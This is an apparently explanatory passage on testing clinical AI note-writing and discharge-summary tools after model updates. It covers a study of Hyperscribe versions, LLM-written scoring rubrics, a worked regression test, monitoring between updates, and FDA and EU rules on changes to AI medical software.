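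Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring rubrics, two working independently on each case. Each rubric lists weighted criteria for what a good note for that case should contain. A language model judges how fully a note meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted average, from 0 to 100%. A note that meets criteria worth 8 of 10 points scores 80%, regardless of what the other 2 points were for.

Each clinician also picked the best and worst of three to five notes for the case. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three scoring runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed this test.

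Each version of Hyperscribe generated ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models. In the table, the lower quartile is the value that a quarter of the scores fall below.

| Version | What changed | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
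| 4 | Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest base models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Switching between models to save money | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of work on the software changed the median score by less than one point, while the new base models coincided with a rise of 11.4 points. In version 4, the lower quartile rose by 8.5 points although the median fell slightly, so the weaker notes had improved. Version 5 still had a standard deviation of 28 points, so some notes scored very badly.

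The choice of supplier mattered too. Of the notes by Anthropic's models that clinicians picked as either the best or the worst for a case, 72.1% were picked as the best, compared with 56.8% for OpenAI's models. The clinicians did not know which company's model had written each note. A vendor that changed supplier could therefore change the quality of its notes even if it changed nothing else.

### Rubrics written by a language model

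Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write one rubric per case. A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, assuming a rate of $100 an hour, while an o3 rubric cost about two cents. The researchers ranked each case's ten notes by each rubric and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed.

| | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
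| Versions 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Versions 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

In the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But about two-thirds of the earlier gap closed because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before. Most of the later notes were good, so they were harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in o3's rubrics, which is puzzling because o3 apparently wrote them only once. The notes had changed, and perhaps o3's criteria better captured the differences that remained.

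Machine-written rubrics therefore look useful for checking many cases cheaply, but agreement on a ranking doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous omission. The study measured how faithfully the notes recorded the visit, not the quality of the care. Canvas Medical funded the study, and four of its nine authors work for the company.

### A regression test, step by step

A regression test checks whether a new version fails at something the old version did correctly. Suppose the hospital from the discharge-summary example now uses a tool whose vendor wants to update the base model.

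For each version of the tool it is comparing, the team first records the dated version of the base model, the prompt, the settings and the software, and keeps a copy of the knowledge base. If possible, the team should change only one of these at a time so that it can tell what caused any difference in the results.

Next, the team runs both versions on a stored set of past cases, each with a list of facts that the summary must contain. Re-running only the cases that the update seems likely to affect would save money, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests that this is unsafe. In its programming tests, a signal based on changes in the model's probabilities predicted new failures fairly well for one update of the Qwen models but much less well for the next.

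The same judge should score both versions of the tool. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, updating the judge changed its scores, sometimes in opposite directions within one model family. If the old judge is no longer available, the team has to re-score the old version's summaries with the new judge.

The team then compares the results case by case. Here are invented results for 600 stored cases:

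| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 516 | 24 |
| **Old version fails** | 33 | 27 |

The pass rate rises from 90% to 91.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to +4 points, so the new version would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points. But 24 summaries that were acceptable with the old version are unacceptable with the new one.

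Physicians should read every newly failed case that the team had marked as high-risk in advance, comparing the new summary with the old one. Suppose two of the new summaries leave out the instruction to stop a blood thinner. The team should run those two cases several more times on both versions, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the new version keeps leaving out the instruction and the old one keeps including it, the hospital should refuse the update until the vendor fixes the problem, even though the average improved.

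Even if a re-test shows no new failures in 100 high-risk cases, the true rate of new failures in such cases could be as high as 3%.

For tools that sort cases into categories, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here, g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. In a tool like AI Consult, it could be the color of the alert. If an update turns 5% of visits from green to red and another 5% from red to green, the number of red alerts stays the same, but D is 10%. D does not count an alert that stays red for a different and wrong reason, so the team also has to score the content of the alerts.

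*RADE* recommends testing on a set of new cases as well as the stored ones. A vendor that keeps adjusting its prompt until the stored cases pass may barely improve the tool's performance on other cases. The stored cases also need updating, because a summary that follows this year's guideline could fail when checked against last year's list of facts.

Finally, the hospital needs to be able to undo the change, so the vendor should keep the old version ready to run for some weeks after the switch. This is easy with an open-weight model, because the hospital can keep the weights, but impossible once a developer has withdrawn a commercial model. The hospital can then switch to another model that has already passed the test, or work without the tool. Restoring an old knowledge base may also bring back outdated advice.

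### How much to re-test after each change

No study has established how much testing each kind of change needs, but a reasonable division would be:

| Change | Minimum re-testing |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or layout | A look at a few cases on screen |
| Edited prompt | All stored cases, plus new ones for the problem that the edit addresses |
| Refreshed knowledge base | Questions whose answers have changed, plus all stored cases |
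| New version of the same base model | Stored and fresh cases, new cut-offs, then silent running |
| Another developer's base model | The same, with an adapted prompt, then a supervised pilot |
| New alert design or timing | A pilot with clinicians, even if the tool's advice stays the same |
| New group of patients, users or decisions | A new evaluation, possibly a trial |

A refreshed knowledge base needs testing on more than the new guideline, because new documents can push useful passages out of the top search results for unrelated questions. The tool may also mix old and new advice, so *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) scores models separately on endorsing the current recommendation and rejecting the outdated one. The models it tested did better on some kinds of guideline change than on others.

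### Monitoring between updates

Monitoring can catch unannounced changes. Users' ratings are too rare to rely on, as Saint-Luc found, but the tool's own records can help. If a clinic network has 1,000 visits a day and 20% end with a red alert, chance alone would usually move the daily share by no more than 2.5 points, so a jump to 25% would stand out within a day. An error that affects one visit in 2,000 would not show up in this figure, so staff also need an easy way to report incidents.

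A rise in red alerts could also come from a flu outbreak or a group of new clinicians. Running the same 50 stored cases every night would help distinguish these causes from a change in the model or software. If the live figures change but the stored cases give the same results, the patients or the staff have probably changed. If the results for the stored cases change too, the team should suspect the model or the software.

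### US rules

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a say over an update depends on whether the tool is legally a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains the four conditions that decision-support software must meet to fall outside the definition:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patterns of repeated measurements.
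- It works with medical information such as records, test results and guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, not patients, and does not replace their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional has too little time to check it. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason. The agency also says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

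The FDA's examples of non-devices include software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers by gathering follow-up instructions and medication needs. The hospital's discharge tool may well not be a device either, although the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots. If the tool is not a device, the FDA's device rules don't require anyone to re-test it.

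An update can change a tool's legal status. If a new base model can read images and the vendor starts offering to interpret X-rays, that function is a medical device. A function that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack at some future time would also become a device if an update made it predict the risk in the next 24 hours.

A device manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the FDA has approved in advance. The plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. These parts are the same in the current guidance, from August 2025, and the previous edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024).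 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes how such plans work in each approval route.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the last version and the original, because small losses add up. Four updates that each lower accuracy by 1 point would all stay within a 3-point margin when compared only with the previous version, but together they would leave the tool 4 points worse than the version the FDA reviewed. If a change fails the criteria set in advance and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must not release the change under the plan. The plan should also cover how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device.

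These plans are better suited to a company that retrains its own model on new data than to one that rents a general model. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to adopt whatever model the developer releases next year is not specific, and the vendor cannot describe how the developer will train that model. The six example products in the guidance include skin-lesion and ventilator software, but no chatbot or note-writing tool. A vendor could perhaps plan a switch to a named model, with tests fixed in advance, but would have to ask the FDA whether that is acceptable.

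### EU rules

In the EU, AI medical devices fall under both the medical-device rules and the high-risk part of the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The device rules already apply, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national assessment systems were late. AI systems covered by the device rules now have until August 2, 2028 to comply with those duties, Morgan Lewis (2026) reports. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2, 2027.

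The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a term that excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach. The Council of the EU is still discussing a revision of the EU's medical device rules, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

Some tools will fall outside the high-risk rules because the 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users or makes a service more efficient. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that software for writing visit notes could count as low-risk administrative AI, but that many healthcare providers delay using it to avoid the legal uncertainty.

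### Who has to re-test

For a medical device, the legal duty falls mainly on the manufacturer, usually the vendor rather than the developer of the base model. The developer can test a new model on general medical questions, but it doesn't have every vendor's prompts and knowledge base. The vendor can test the whole tool, but not with each hospital's records and staff. A hospital that builds its own tool, as Saint-Luc did, takes on the vendor's work too.

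The contract matters more for a tool outside the device rules. A hospital can ask for advance notice of changes, a version history, the vendor's regression results and the right to keep the old version for a fixed period. It should still run its own high-risk test cases, since the vendor's tests may not include the hospital's drugs or patients. A vendor that rents a commercial model can promise notice only of changes the model's developer announces, so the hospital needs the nightly test cases even with a good contract.
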